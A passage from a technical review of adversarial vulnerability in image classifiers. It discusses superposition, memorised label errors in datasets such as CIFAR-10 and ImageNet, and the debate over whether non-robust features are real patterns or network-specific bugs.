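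This account does not depend on wrong labels or misleading cues, since all 100 features could be real and correctly learned. Superposition is also hard to avoid in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, must distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using only 512 dimensions in its last layer.

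### Changing superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with small models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct the inputs. Such a model can represent more features when most of them are zero on most inputs, because they then rarely interfere. The researchers could therefore control the amount of superposition by changing the share of active features. They trained 30 models, with this share ranging from 100% down to 10%, and attacked each with a perturbation of up to 10% of the average input length.

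The attacks increased the reconstruction error more in models with more superposition. With a second kind of attack, calculated directly from the feature directions, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped temporarily where the models arranged features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Activating one feature in such a pair makes the reading of the other negative, and the model's output function sets negative readings to zero.

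Changing the share of active features changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make models with sparse features look more robust, which would hide the effect of superposition rather than create it.

They also tested the reverse, whether making a model more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in an example they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. But the robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

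### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured their overlap indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of entries in a large learned dictionary. Rebuilding the activations should be harder if the layer contains many overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis fitted autoencoders to the layers of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with adversarial budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

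Gorton and Lewis infer that robust training had reduced superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may have varied along fewer directions, which could also make them easier to reconstruct. In a further test, projected gradient descent raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage of the network from about 126 per position to 351, while the single-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The superposition account predicts that attacks activate many features at once, but the dictionary entries may not match the features the network uses.

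Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders in a different way and got conflicting results. They calculated the share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of a layer's total dictionary activity that goes to each entry, and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active entries give *F* = 4. If one entry accounts for 97% of the activity and three others for 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

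Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training often increased the number of effective features, *F*. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect *F* to fall everywhere. On tasks with two classes, *F* rose to as much as twice its original value, while on tasks with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the late layers gained up to four times as many.

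This counts against the simple claim that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition. Interference could still cause adversarial examples, because a network could hold more features, arranged so that their overlaps do less damage. The measure also depends heavily on how well the autoencoder fits. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks, and they leave the causal question open.

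### Interference between classes

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025), Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the correct label after every attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes.

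As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with "horse" pointing in the opposite direction to "dog", and "donkey" opposite to "cat". Its score for "horse" is then the evidence for a horse minus the evidence for a dog, and its score for "donkey" is the evidence for a donkey minus the evidence for a cat.

| | Horse evidence | Donkey evidence | Dog evidence | Cat evidence | "Horse" score | "Donkey" score |
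|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After the attack | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The attack changes each kind of evidence by 0.13. The evidence for a horse is still the strongest, so the true answer is unchanged, but the network now outputs "donkey". With four separate dimensions, it would have compared 0.87 with 0.83 and output the correct answer.

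In general, the best attack from one class to another changes each input in proportion to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

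The account also gives a reason why perturbations transfer between models. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated in the training data, networks with different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. A strong correlation pattern across all the classes made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. On the non-robust-features view, networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns, but these results suggest that how they arrange those patterns also matters.

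For photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They measured whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original one and the target. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

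So superposition in the last layer can determine the form of an attack. But attacks still succeeded when that layer had ten dimensions for ten classes, and the overlaps then predicted little about the attacks. The weakness may have come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

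The width of the narrow layer is the closest thing to a control for superposition in these real networks, but it is crude because it affects only one layer and also changes what the network can learn. The CIFAR-10 transformer was 58.7% accurate on ordinary images when the layer had two dimensions, compared with 89.3% when it had ten. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to set the amount of superposition in a real model. Until someone finds one, nobody can measure how much of an ordinary network's adversarial error removing superposition would eliminate.

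### Features built to be non-robust

Elimadi asked why adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy models. He used the same set-up of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but decided beforehand which features would be robust by multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. He then compared ordinary and adversarial training at four levels of sparsity. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity.

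The chosen feature strengths make the exact match less surprising. The attack could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, nearly all of which comes from the strong features. This limit works out at roughly 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sparsity. Weak features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker could erase or fake any one of them with a change several times smaller than the limit. A strong feature has a value of about 5 or 6 when active, and the attacker could change it by only a fraction of that. Ignoring a weak feature also adds very little to the model's loss, because the loss is the squared reconstruction error and a feature 30 times weaker contributes 900 times less to it.

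Elimadi says that the results can be sensitive to the ratio between the strengths, and that he chose the values partly to keep training stable. He also chose the four sparsity levels from a range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features. A harder test would vary the strengths continuously and check whether the model drops features at the point where the attacker can first overwhelm them. The toy model has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means weak and easy to overwrite, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the term for patterns that predict a label until an attack reverses them.

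The experiment also leaves open whether reducing superposition makes a model robust. In Elimadi's account, adversarial training first removes the fragile features, and superposition then falls because the model has fewer features to represent. The model might therefore have become robust because it no longer uses features that an attacker can overwrite, and the reduced overlap might be a side effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the same features and change only how much their directions overlap.

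## How much wrong labels explain in ordinary datasets

The theorems about memorised wrong labels apply to any classifier that fits its training data exactly. How much they explain about real networks depends on how many labels in common datasets are wrong, what kinds of mistakes these are, and whether the datasets are large enough for the theorems to apply.

### How common wrong labels are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. They had a network predict each image's label without training on that image. They used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong and flagged that many images, starting with those for which the predictions most strongly favoured another label. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and its label counted as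 wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

| Dataset | Images in the set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

Nobody checked the unflagged images, so the true rates are probably higher. But about a fifth of the confirmed ImageNet errors were incomplete labels rather than wrong ones, since most workers saw both the recorded object and the one the network predicted.

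A complete check of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found about twice as many errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that a viewer notices immediately. The annotators also saw suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The annotators were not experts on animal species, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

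The measured error rate also depends on who checks the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, excluded the images these annotators were unsure about and found an error rate of 11.1%. An earlier relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. In the CIFAR-10 test set, where about 50 people voted on each image, the most common vote differed from the recorded label for 0.8% of images.

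These audits mostly cover test and validation images, but a network memorises training labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a check of ImageNet's training set that used only a model's predictions, which agreed with about 90% of the labels. The other 10% include the model's own mistakes, so 10% isn't the rate of wrong labels. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are about as accurate as its test labels, roughly 270 to 400 of them are wrong.

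### Wrong labels that a network can predict

The theorems assume that each label flips independently of the image. Guo's figures suggest that many real errors depend on the image. A ResNet-50 predicted a different label from the recorded one for a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, and 28% of the recorded labels on those images were wrong. So about 7% of all images had a wrong label that the network did not predict. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, the network must have predicted the recorded wrong label for the remaining 4% of images, or more than a third of the errors. If the wrong labels had been random, it would have matched about one in a thousand of them.

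The network had not trained on these images. Either its training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, or it confuses the same classes as the people who labelled the images. In both cases it can reproduce the error without memorising the image. The errors most like isolated noise are those that none of the 66 networks and vision transformers in Guo's main group reproduced. By the same arithmetic, these are only about a fifth of the total.

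Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test images, larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels than smaller ones and were less accurate against the corrected labels. A network that learns a mistake as a general rule makes ordinary errors on new images. This is a different problem from adversarial examples, which are misclassified images very close to correctly classified ones.

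### The sample-size objection

Paleka and Sanyal point out that their theorem cannot explain the experiments, because it requires a mislabelled example in most of the small balls that cover the data. They estimate that for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the theorem would need at least 10<sup>784</sup> examples for perturbations of up to 0.2 in the maximum norm. Yet adding wrong labels to 50,000 MNIST images clearly raised the adversarial error.

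Their estimate is rough. A ball of radius 0.1 spans a fifth of each pixel's range, so covering the whole space of possible images takes exactly 5<sup>784</sup> balls, or about 10<sup>548</sup>, which is just as unattainable.

Real digits occupy only a tiny part of that space, so far fewer balls might be enough. Paleka and Sanyal test this possibility with the CIFAR-10 curves from the earlier experiments. Suppose the images vary in only *k* independent ways. The number of mislabelled images within a distance ρ of a given photograph is then proportional to ηρ<sup>*k*</sup>, where η is the noise rate. If nearby mislabelled images cause the errors, two settings with the same adversarial error should have about the same value of ηρ<sup>*k*</sup>. By their reading of the curves, seven times as much noise cut the budget needed for the same adversarial error to a quarter. That gives

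$$4^k\approx 7,\qquad k\approx 1.4.$$

Photographs of animals and vehicles vary in far more than 1.4 ways. With a more plausible *k* of 20, seven times as much noise would have reduced the required budget by only about 9%, instead of by three quarters. The wrong labels therefore had an effect well beyond their immediate surroundings.

Later theory has the same difficulty. Under the bound in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, the adversarial error is not certain to stop shrinking with more data until the perturbation is of order *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, for *n* examples with *d* inputs. For 50,000 examples and 784 inputs this is 0.99, almost the full range of an input that runs from 0 to 1. The paper calls the effect a "blessing of dimensionality".

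### A robust classifier that fits every wrong label

A better proof would still need further assumptions to remove the objection, because Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which memorised noise does almost no harm. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, and the true label depends on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2. The training set contains 1.01<sup>*d*</sup> examples drawn from this sphere, and any share of their labels below 100% may be flipped. The classifier gives the recorded label at each training example and the true label everywhere else.

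An attacker who can move an input by less than 1/4 has two ways to cause an error:

- The attacker can move the input onto a mislabelled training example. But two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so hardly any input has a training example within reach.
- The attacker can move the input across the true boundary. But in many dimensions a typical coordinate is close to zero, so hardly any input has a first coordinate near 1/2.

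A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions 1.01<sup>*d*</sup> is about 19 trillion examples. Even if 40% of the labels were wrong, this classifier would fit every label and have an adversarial error close to zero.

Ordinary training would not produce this classifier, since its predictions change at isolated points. But it shows that fitting wrong labels is not enough to cause widespread adversarial errors in a dataset of realistic size. Something about the data or how networks fit them must make these errors more common.

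### How one wrong label could affect many inputs

Paleka and Sanyal's answer is inductive bias, which they illustrate with the T-shaped regions described earlier. The damage depends on the width of the Ts' bars. Suppose the inputs lie on a line of length 100, with donkeys in the left half and horses in the right. Ten training examples are mislabelled, five in each half, and the attacker can move an input by at most 0.1.

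If the classifier is wrong only at the ten mislabelled points, each one makes a stretch of length 0.2 vulnerable, so at most 2% of inputs are vulnerable. Suppose instead that the classifier can only fit a donkey labelled "horse" with a T-shaped "horse" region, whose bar lies just above the line and extends 5 to either side. The five Ts in the left half can then make all the donkeys vulnerable, which is half of all inputs. The training examples and the wrong labels are the same in both cases.

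The theorem behind this example assumes the wide bars, so it doesn't show that networks produce them. Paleka and Sanyal looked for similar shapes in a small experiment. They drew 50 points in three dimensions. The first coordinate determined each point's label, and the third was always close to zero. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until the networks fitted every label.

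Within the plane where the third coordinate is zero, changes of up to 0.04 could alter the networks' answers only in small discs around the mislabelled points. But 0.04 above or below that plane, the networks gave almost every point the same answer. An attacker could therefore change the answer for nearly any input by moving it along the third coordinate, in which the training data hardly varied. This pattern appeared in all three runs and fits the idea of wide bars, although 50 points in three dimensions are much simpler data than photographs.

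Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that this happens generally in networks with one hidden layer. For a network with *k* hidden units and *d* input dimensions, they expect a constant share of inputs to be vulnerable once the number of training examples reaches some polynomial in *k* and *d*, divided by the noise rate. If that polynomial were *k* × *d*, the threshold for a network with 100 hidden units and MNIST-sized images (*d* = 784) would be 784,000 examples at a noise rate of 10%, compared with 10<sup>548</sup> or more in the general theorem.

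The conjecture appears to be still open. Hao and Zhang have perhaps come closest to proving it, by extending their result on linear models to networks with one hidden layer whose weights barely change during training. But their networks predict numbers instead of classes, and the proof depends on particular conditions on the data. The proof shows that a training method can spread the damage from noise widely in many dimensions, a question the construction on the sphere left open.

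### Human errors and random errors

Most experiments on memorised noise flip labels at random. To allow tests with real mistakes, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. About 18% of their individual labels differed from the originals, but a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. Each CIFAR-100 image had only one annotator, who chose from 100 classes, and 40.20% of those labels differed from the originals.

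The mistakes depended on what the images showed. People often confused trucks with cars, and they mistook about a fifth of the snakes and worms for each other. Wei and colleagues found that even within a class, the errors depended on the individual image.

Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet-34 on three versions of each dataset: one with the original labels, one with human labels, and one with the original labels plus uniform random errors at the same rate as the errors in the human labels. They trained each network until it fitted all its labels, then attacked it using projected gradient descent with a range of limits on the perturbation's maximum norm.

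On both datasets, random label errors led to more adversarial errors than human label errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

This is strong evidence against a large role for wrong labels in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The human labels contain about 4,500 errors, more than ten times the likely number in the original training set, yet they made little difference. Networks trained on the original labels are already very fragile, like the ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked.

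The random errors made the network less robust, so the few hundred errors in the original labels had still left room for the human errors to do damage. People also made those original errors, which are therefore more likely to resemble the harmless human errors than the random ones. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers one architecture on small images. ImageNet has a much higher error rate, and its errors may not be as harmless.

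### Why human errors may do less harm

Paleka and Sanyal suggest that human labelling errors fall mostly on rare cases. A wrong label on a rare case exposes fewer inputs to adversarial attack than one on a common kind of image can, because few inputs resemble the rare case.

They prove this for a simple distribution. In an example of such a distribution, half of all photographs belong to 10 common kinds and the other half to 100,000 rare kinds. An attacker can turn any photograph into any other of the same kind, but not into one of a different kind. The training set has 10,000 photographs, 500 of which are mislabelled, and the classifier is wrong only on those 500.

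- If the errors are random, about 250 of them fall on the 10 common kinds, or roughly 25 on each. The attacker can cause an error on every common photograph, which is half of all inputs.
- If all 500 errors fall on rare kinds, they affect at most 500 of the 100,000. The attacker can cause errors on at most 0.25% of inputs.

Paleka and Sanyal used Feldman's memorisation score to check whether human labelling errors fall on rare cases. In CIFAR-10, images that people had mislabelled had higher scores on average than the others. This supports the explanation if the scores come from networks trained on the original labels. If the networks were trained on the human labels, the result would be weak evidence, because a wrong label raises an image's score even when the image is typical.

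Human and random errors also differ in which wrong label an image gets. A person who mislabels a truck usually calls it a car, while a random wrong label is just as likely to be "frog". A network might fit "car" by shifting an existing boundary slightly, but to fit "frog" it has to create an exception among the trucks. The similarity of the classes, rather than the rarity of the images, could therefore explain why human errors are harmless.

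Two further training sets would distinguish between these explanations. In one, researchers would keep the images that people mislabelled but give each a random wrong label. In the other, they would choose images at random and give each a wrong label that people typically choose for its class. The first set should do little harm if rarity matters, and the second should do little harm if similarity matters.

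### Random flips and worst-case flips

Paleka and Sanyal's theorem comparing random flips with a poisoner's also specifies how much data the random flips need. If the poisoner exposes a share *R* of all inputs with *N* wrong labels, then random flips at a rate η expose at least half that share at twice the budget, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the training set has at least

$$T=\frac{2N}{\eta R}\Big(\log N+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

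examples. Take a poisoner who corrupts 1% of 50,000 labels, so that *N* is 500, and exposes half of all inputs. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.8 million examples. The random errors occur at the same rate of 1%, but there are about 18,000 of them, compared with the poisoner's 500.

The proof counts only inputs that lie within the budget of a mislabelled training example. It leaves out any wider regions that a network creates around its memorised labels, and those regions seem to be what matters for images. Few photographs lie within a small budget of one another, so by this count even a poisoner could expose very few inputs. This makes *R* very small and the required dataset very large. The theorem is therefore of little use for comparing a poisoner with random noise in a real image network.

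### A direct test by relabelling

Researchers could measure how much wrong labels contribute by correcting them and training again. CIFAR-10 is small enough for several people to check all 50,000 training labels. Researchers could then train one group of networks on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, using the same architecture, training method and set of random starting points. Every network would have to fit all its labels.

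The attacks should cover a range of budgets, because at a large budget both groups would be wrong on almost every image, which would hide any difference. Some images have no clear correct label. Removing them would change the data as well as the labels, so researchers could remove the same images from both groups.

The experiment would measure how much wrong labels contribute to adversarial examples, which Sanyal and colleagues describe them only as partly causing. If the two groups differed no more than networks with different random starting points usually do, the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 would not be an important cause of its adversarial examples. The same test on ImageNet would be more informative, because far more of its labels are wrong, but it would mean checking about 1.28 million training images. Researchers could reduce the work by using a subset of the classes, preferably including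 animal species that non-experts find hard to tell apart.

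## Whether fragile patterns reflect the world or the dataset

A faint pattern that helps a network recognise horses may come from the horses themselves, like the fine texture of their coats. It may instead come from the dataset, for instance if most of the horse pictures were supplied by one agency that compressed its files in its own way. Or an adversarial attack may use neither kind of pattern and exploit a flaw that only one trained network has.

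Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images to make a network predict a target class, then trained new networks on those images with the target's label. The new networks recognised unmodified test photographs, so at least some perturbations contain more than the quirks of one network. But traces of a photo agency's compression would produce the same result if the test photographs came from the same agency.

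### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on this experiment and replies to them. In one comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for perturbations that fool one network without using anything other networks have also learned.

An ordinary attack mixes the two. When it turns a dog into a "plane", the gradient probably makes the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and other networks respond to blue as well. To leave such cues out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>10</sub>, with the same design and data but different random starting points. He then changed each image to lower

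$$L(f,x,y_{\mathrm{target}})+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term is small when the attacked network *f* predicts the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still predict the true class *y*.

Nakkiran used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10, and limited the perturbations to 8/255 in the maximum norm or 2.5 in the Euclidean norm. He tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network that he had not used in the attack. He also repeated the next-class experiment, in which every perturbed frog image gets the label "horse", and tested the resulting network against both the true labels and the shifted ones.

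| Norm | Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the images, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to classify frogs as horses, matching the training labels, and learned nothing about real horses from the perturbations. Its accuracy on the true labels was therefore below the 10% expected from guessing.

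All the networks had learned from the same photographs, so the extra term removes any pattern they share, whether the texture of a coat, a compression trace or a memorised wrong label. What remains is a weakness specific to one network. The result proves that such weaknesses exist and that an attacker who looks for them can almost always find them, but it doesn't show how often ordinary attacks use them.

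### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also constructs a dataset that, he argues, has no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is either all black (pixel value −1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A classifier that averages the pixels and checks the sign gives the right colour even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9.

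Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image, although the network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Both kinds of noise were necessary for this loss of robustness. Nakkiran's intuition is that the network first learns the right boundary and then has to become very steep to fit the flipped labels. The toy-MNIST experiments of Sanyal and colleagues show the same dependence on pixel noise.

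To say that the squares have no non-robust features, Nakkiran has to reject Ilyas and colleagues' definition. He could define a function that equals the average brightness while every pixel is within its expected range, and changes sign if any pixel leaves it. This function predicts the colour perfectly on the data, but an attacker can reverse its prediction by making the brightest pixel slightly brighter. By their definition it is a useful, non-robust feature, and one can build a similar function for any dataset. Nakkiran concludes that the definition reveals nothing about the data themselves. He prefers a definition that depends only on the geometry of the data, but says he knows of no satisfactory one.

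The squares have a much higher rate of label noise than CIFAR-10, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does.

### The authors' reply

The abstract of the original paper says that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make a weaker claim in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They accept that adversarial examples can also come from overfitting, and they call the squares a neat demonstration of this. They also say that the dataset alone isn't responsible, since some architectures might be unable to learn a fragile pattern it contains. Their thesis is that fixing individual models' faults won't be enough, because attacks can also reverse patterns that help a model classify ordinary images.

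Nakkiran's perturbations support Ilyas and colleagues on one point, the link they had found between learning from perturbations and being fooled by them.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different problem with the random-target version. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for horses and −1 for donkeys, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero among images labelled "horse". Perturbing those images towards "horse" raises the average to 0.1, so a new network can still learn something from the visible feature. Goh found that such features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of a total of 88%. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this can happen, and point out that they designed the next-class version to exclude it.

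Another comment, by Eric Wallace, showed that networks can learn from ordinary images with wrong labels. The authors explain that a mediocre network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so call a horse in a meadow a "frog". A new network trained on its answers learns that green means "frog", and does better than chance on real frogs. But the green comes from the places where people photograph frogs. The authors still count it as a useful feature, because they only ask whether a feature helps with new images from the same dataset.

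### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, set a stricter standard. Someone can plant a meaningless mark in training images and make a network associate it with a class, so usefulness to a classifier proves little. They propose that a real feature should be useful whichever way a network learns. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that need none:

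- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's outputs, this time with labels. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got when the same method learned from ordinary images, and called the ratio relative usefulness.

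They made their training sets from randomly chosen starting photographs by the filtering recipe of Ilyas and colleagues, with an adversarially trained network for a robust set and an ordinary one for a non-robust set. The results for Tiny-ImageNet, which has small pictures in 200 classes, included these ratios:

| Training images | Training with labels | Diffusion | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
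| Robust set | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.775 |
| Non-robust set | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Non-robust features also transferred poorly in the reverse direction. When Li and colleagues made a non-robust CIFAR-10 set by attacking a contrastive network, another contrastive network trained on it scored 60%, but a network trained with labels scored 19%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular learning method.

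A simpler explanation for part of this is that the non-robust patterns are faint. Li and colleagues limited the changes in the non-robust set to a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value, but set no limit for the robust set. If the pixel values of a typical picture vary by about 0.25 around their average, the faint pattern accounts for about 0.009²/0.25², or 0.13%, of the variation. A network that learns by filling in missing parts can ignore the pattern with almost no increase in error. Training with labels rewards the network for finding it, since the visible object doesn't match the label. A network that fills in missing parts could ignore a faint but real texture of horses' coats as easily as a compression trace.

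Even if a pattern were useful to several methods, that would not prove it is genuine either. Doersch and colleagues trained their network without labels, and it learned to use the colour fringes that camera lenses produce.

Attacks also transferred poorly between methods, even when the networks had the same architecture, but the design of the attacks partly explains this. An attack on the contrastive loss only reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which moved the network's output as far as possible from its original value, reduced it to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

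### How often attacks use shared patterns

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures what Nakkiran's construction left open, namely how many ordinary adversarial examples are peculiar to one network. For each attacked network, the researchers trained four more from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They measured how far this average moved between the original image *x* and its adversarial version *x*′, and divided by the usual distance between unmodified images of the two classes:

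$$JS_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

Here f̃ is the average output, JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and ρ is the average distance between, say, real frogs and real horses. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing the frog with a horse would. A score near 0 means the outputs hardly changed, and the paper calls such examples adversarial bugs.

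The researchers attacked ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent in the maximum norm. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

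Whether an attack exploits a shared pattern or a weak spot peculiar to one network depends on its budget, the largest change it may make to the input. Exploiting such a weak spot often takes only a tiny change, while reversing a shared pattern takes a larger one. When the budget allows both, a gradient attack mostly uses the shared patterns. At Nakkiran's budget of 8/255, an ordinary attack on an ordinary network almost never relied on a weak spot peculiar to that network.

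Two further results suggest that these are different weaknesses. When the researchers applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to their true label. The researchers also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. This removed many of the weak spots, reducing the share of low-scoring examples from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255. But it left the shared patterns as fragile as before. The average Euclidean change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

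The paper also re-examines Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary training on a robust set gives little protection against strong attacks. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, a network trained this way was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most successful attacks on it also changed the outputs of similar networks, so bugs were not the main reason for its low accuracy. The network had apparently relearned non-robust features from images that were supposed not to contain them. The researchers conclude that a dataset's features depend partly on how a network processes the images.

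Their score separates patterns peculiar to one network from all others, but the four comparison networks learned from the same training images as the attacked one. They would all pick up a trace of the agency's compression, and could all memorise the same wrong labels. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a pattern comes from horses or from the way people collected the pictures. The researchers add that examples probably lie on a spectrum between the two kinds, and that the score may fail where training runs produce very different networks.

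### Medical images

Hospital images carry many traces of scanners and laboratories, so a fragile pattern in them could easily be an artefact. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On tissue images, a network trained only on perturbed images averaged 59.2% accuracy across the classes on unmodified test images, where guessing gives 11%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the average was 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described, since the study did not include a next-class version.

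The researchers also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean test images and on copies with added noise, blur, compression and other changes.

| Images | Network | Clean test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue | Adversarially trained | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarially trained | 72.6% | 60.9% |

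Ignoring the fragile patterns lowered accuracy on clean images and raised it on altered ones, except for pneumonia, where there was no such gain. This is useful to know before using a network in a hospital with poorer images. But blur and compression would destroy the fine structure of real cells as well as a scanner's signature, so we can't tell from the drops in accuracy which of the two the networks had used. The researchers suggest testing on independently sourced images. They also used only one type of convolutional network, and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

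### Unmodified images that mislead a network

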